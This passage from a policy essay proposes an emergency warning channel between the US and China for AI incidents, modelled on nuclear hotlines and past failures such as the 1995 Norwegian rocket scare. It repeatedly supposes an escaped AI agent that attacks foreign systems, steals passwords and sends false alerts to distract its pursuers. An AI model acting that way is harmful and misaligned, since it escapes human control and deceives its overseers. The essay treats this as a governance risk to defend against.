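The closest precedent for an AI channel is a 1971 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. Because the treaty covers unexplained incidents, a government can send a warning before it knows who is at fault. An AI agreement could use the same wording to cover an agent that is attacking foreign systems.

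That treaty also shows that states can accept a binding duty to warn and still keep their weapons secret. The Soviet Union did not have to explain how its missiles worked. But the duty was narrow, and the two governments had an unusually strong shared interest in avoiding nuclear war. Rival states today may see less to gain from reporting an AI agent that has stolen a few passwords.

Later arrangements made communication more routine. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open round-the-clock centers to exchange notices required by arms control treaties. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the same system for serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The channel was fast, but it could not settle the dispute because Russia denied responsibility.

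Even when a line works, a warning can reach the right country but not the people who need it, as happened with OpenAI's email to Services Australia. The same thing happened in January 1995, when Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the officers operating the early warning radar. They detected what looked like it might be a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they concluded that Russia was not under attack.

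The clearest failure involved India and Pakistan, which have a hotline between senior military commanders and a 2007 agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. India admitted the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and Pakistan demanded to know why India had not told it immediately. The nuclear agreement probably did not apply to an unarmed missile. India's silence was still dangerous, because Pakistan had to decide how to respond without knowing whether more missiles were coming. A state affected by an AI agent of unknown origin would have the same problem.

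The United States and China already had lines for their presidents and their defense officials, and these have not always worked. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary, and China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. If either side refuses calls to protest the other's conduct, the AI channel could fail in the kind of crisis where it would be most useful. The agreement should therefore require both sides to receive alerts even when they have suspended other contacts.

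### Why a government might be afraid to send a warning

A warning can help an affected state win a legal claim, since the sender admits that it knew about the activity and often that the activity came from its territory. Officials may worry that lawyers will read the message as a confession. An agreement between states could reassure them, as the European Commission's reporting template reassures companies, with a clause such as this:

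> Sending a notice under this agreement is not an admission of fault or an acceptance of legal responsibility. The sender may correct the notice at any time. Nothing in this clause limits a claim for harm caused by the activity or by a delay in reporting it.

The last sentence matters because a clause that also protected the underlying conduct would let a careless government escape responsibility by sending a short message. Protecting only the notice still gives the sender some reassurance, and a prompt warning may reduce the damage the sender has to pay for.

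A government may also fear that sending an alert will make it look weak. The alert reveals that a laboratory has failed and perhaps which flaw its agent used, and a rival could exploit both. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes fierce competition between the two countries and American accusations that China has stolen AI technology. EconoTimes reported that the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details.

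Confidentiality promises help between allies, but a state should assume that a rival will use whatever it receives. The first message should therefore contain only information the sender can accept the rival having, mainly server addresses, file fingerprints and ways to stop the agent. Regular messages about tests and minor incidents would also make a serious alert less embarrassing, because a rival that hears from a government only when something has gone badly wrong will take any message as a sign of serious trouble.

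The greatest danger is that a rival will treat the warning as cover for an attack. A state could launch an agent deliberately, let it do damage and then apologize for an accident. The recipient may be unable to tell the difference, because an escaped agent and a deliberately launched one can leave the same traces. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes discusses, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for alerts, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. TechSpot reports that American and Chinese security experts have called for a dedicated military hotline to prevent such mistakes, but neither government has publicly endorsed the idea.

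A state may distrust even a truthful warning from a rival. In March 2024, after the United States warned of a terrorist attack in Moscow, Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail meant to intimidate Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city.

A state that sends a warning can make its claim that the escape was accidental more believable through its conduct, though no wording can prove it. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing than one sent after the victim has complained. The sender can also give the recipient facts to check, shut down the copies of the AI on its own territory and help to disable the rest. An attacker could imitate some of this by shutting down a few copies, but it would be unlikely to hand over everything needed to stop its own operation.

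The recipient also has to know that the warning is real. AI can imitate an official's voice, and an escaped agent might send false alerts to distract the people looking for it. Both governments should authenticate written messages with codes exchanged in advance and confirm them by calling a number they already have. A warning should contain information and never a program to install, since few Chinese or American officials would run the other country's software on a government network during a crisis.

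Precautions like these make a warning useful even to a government that doesn't believe the sender's explanation. If the United States sent China a list of network addresses from which an agent was attacking Chinese hospitals, Chinese technicians could block those addresses even if their government still suspected that the Americans had launched the agent on purpose.
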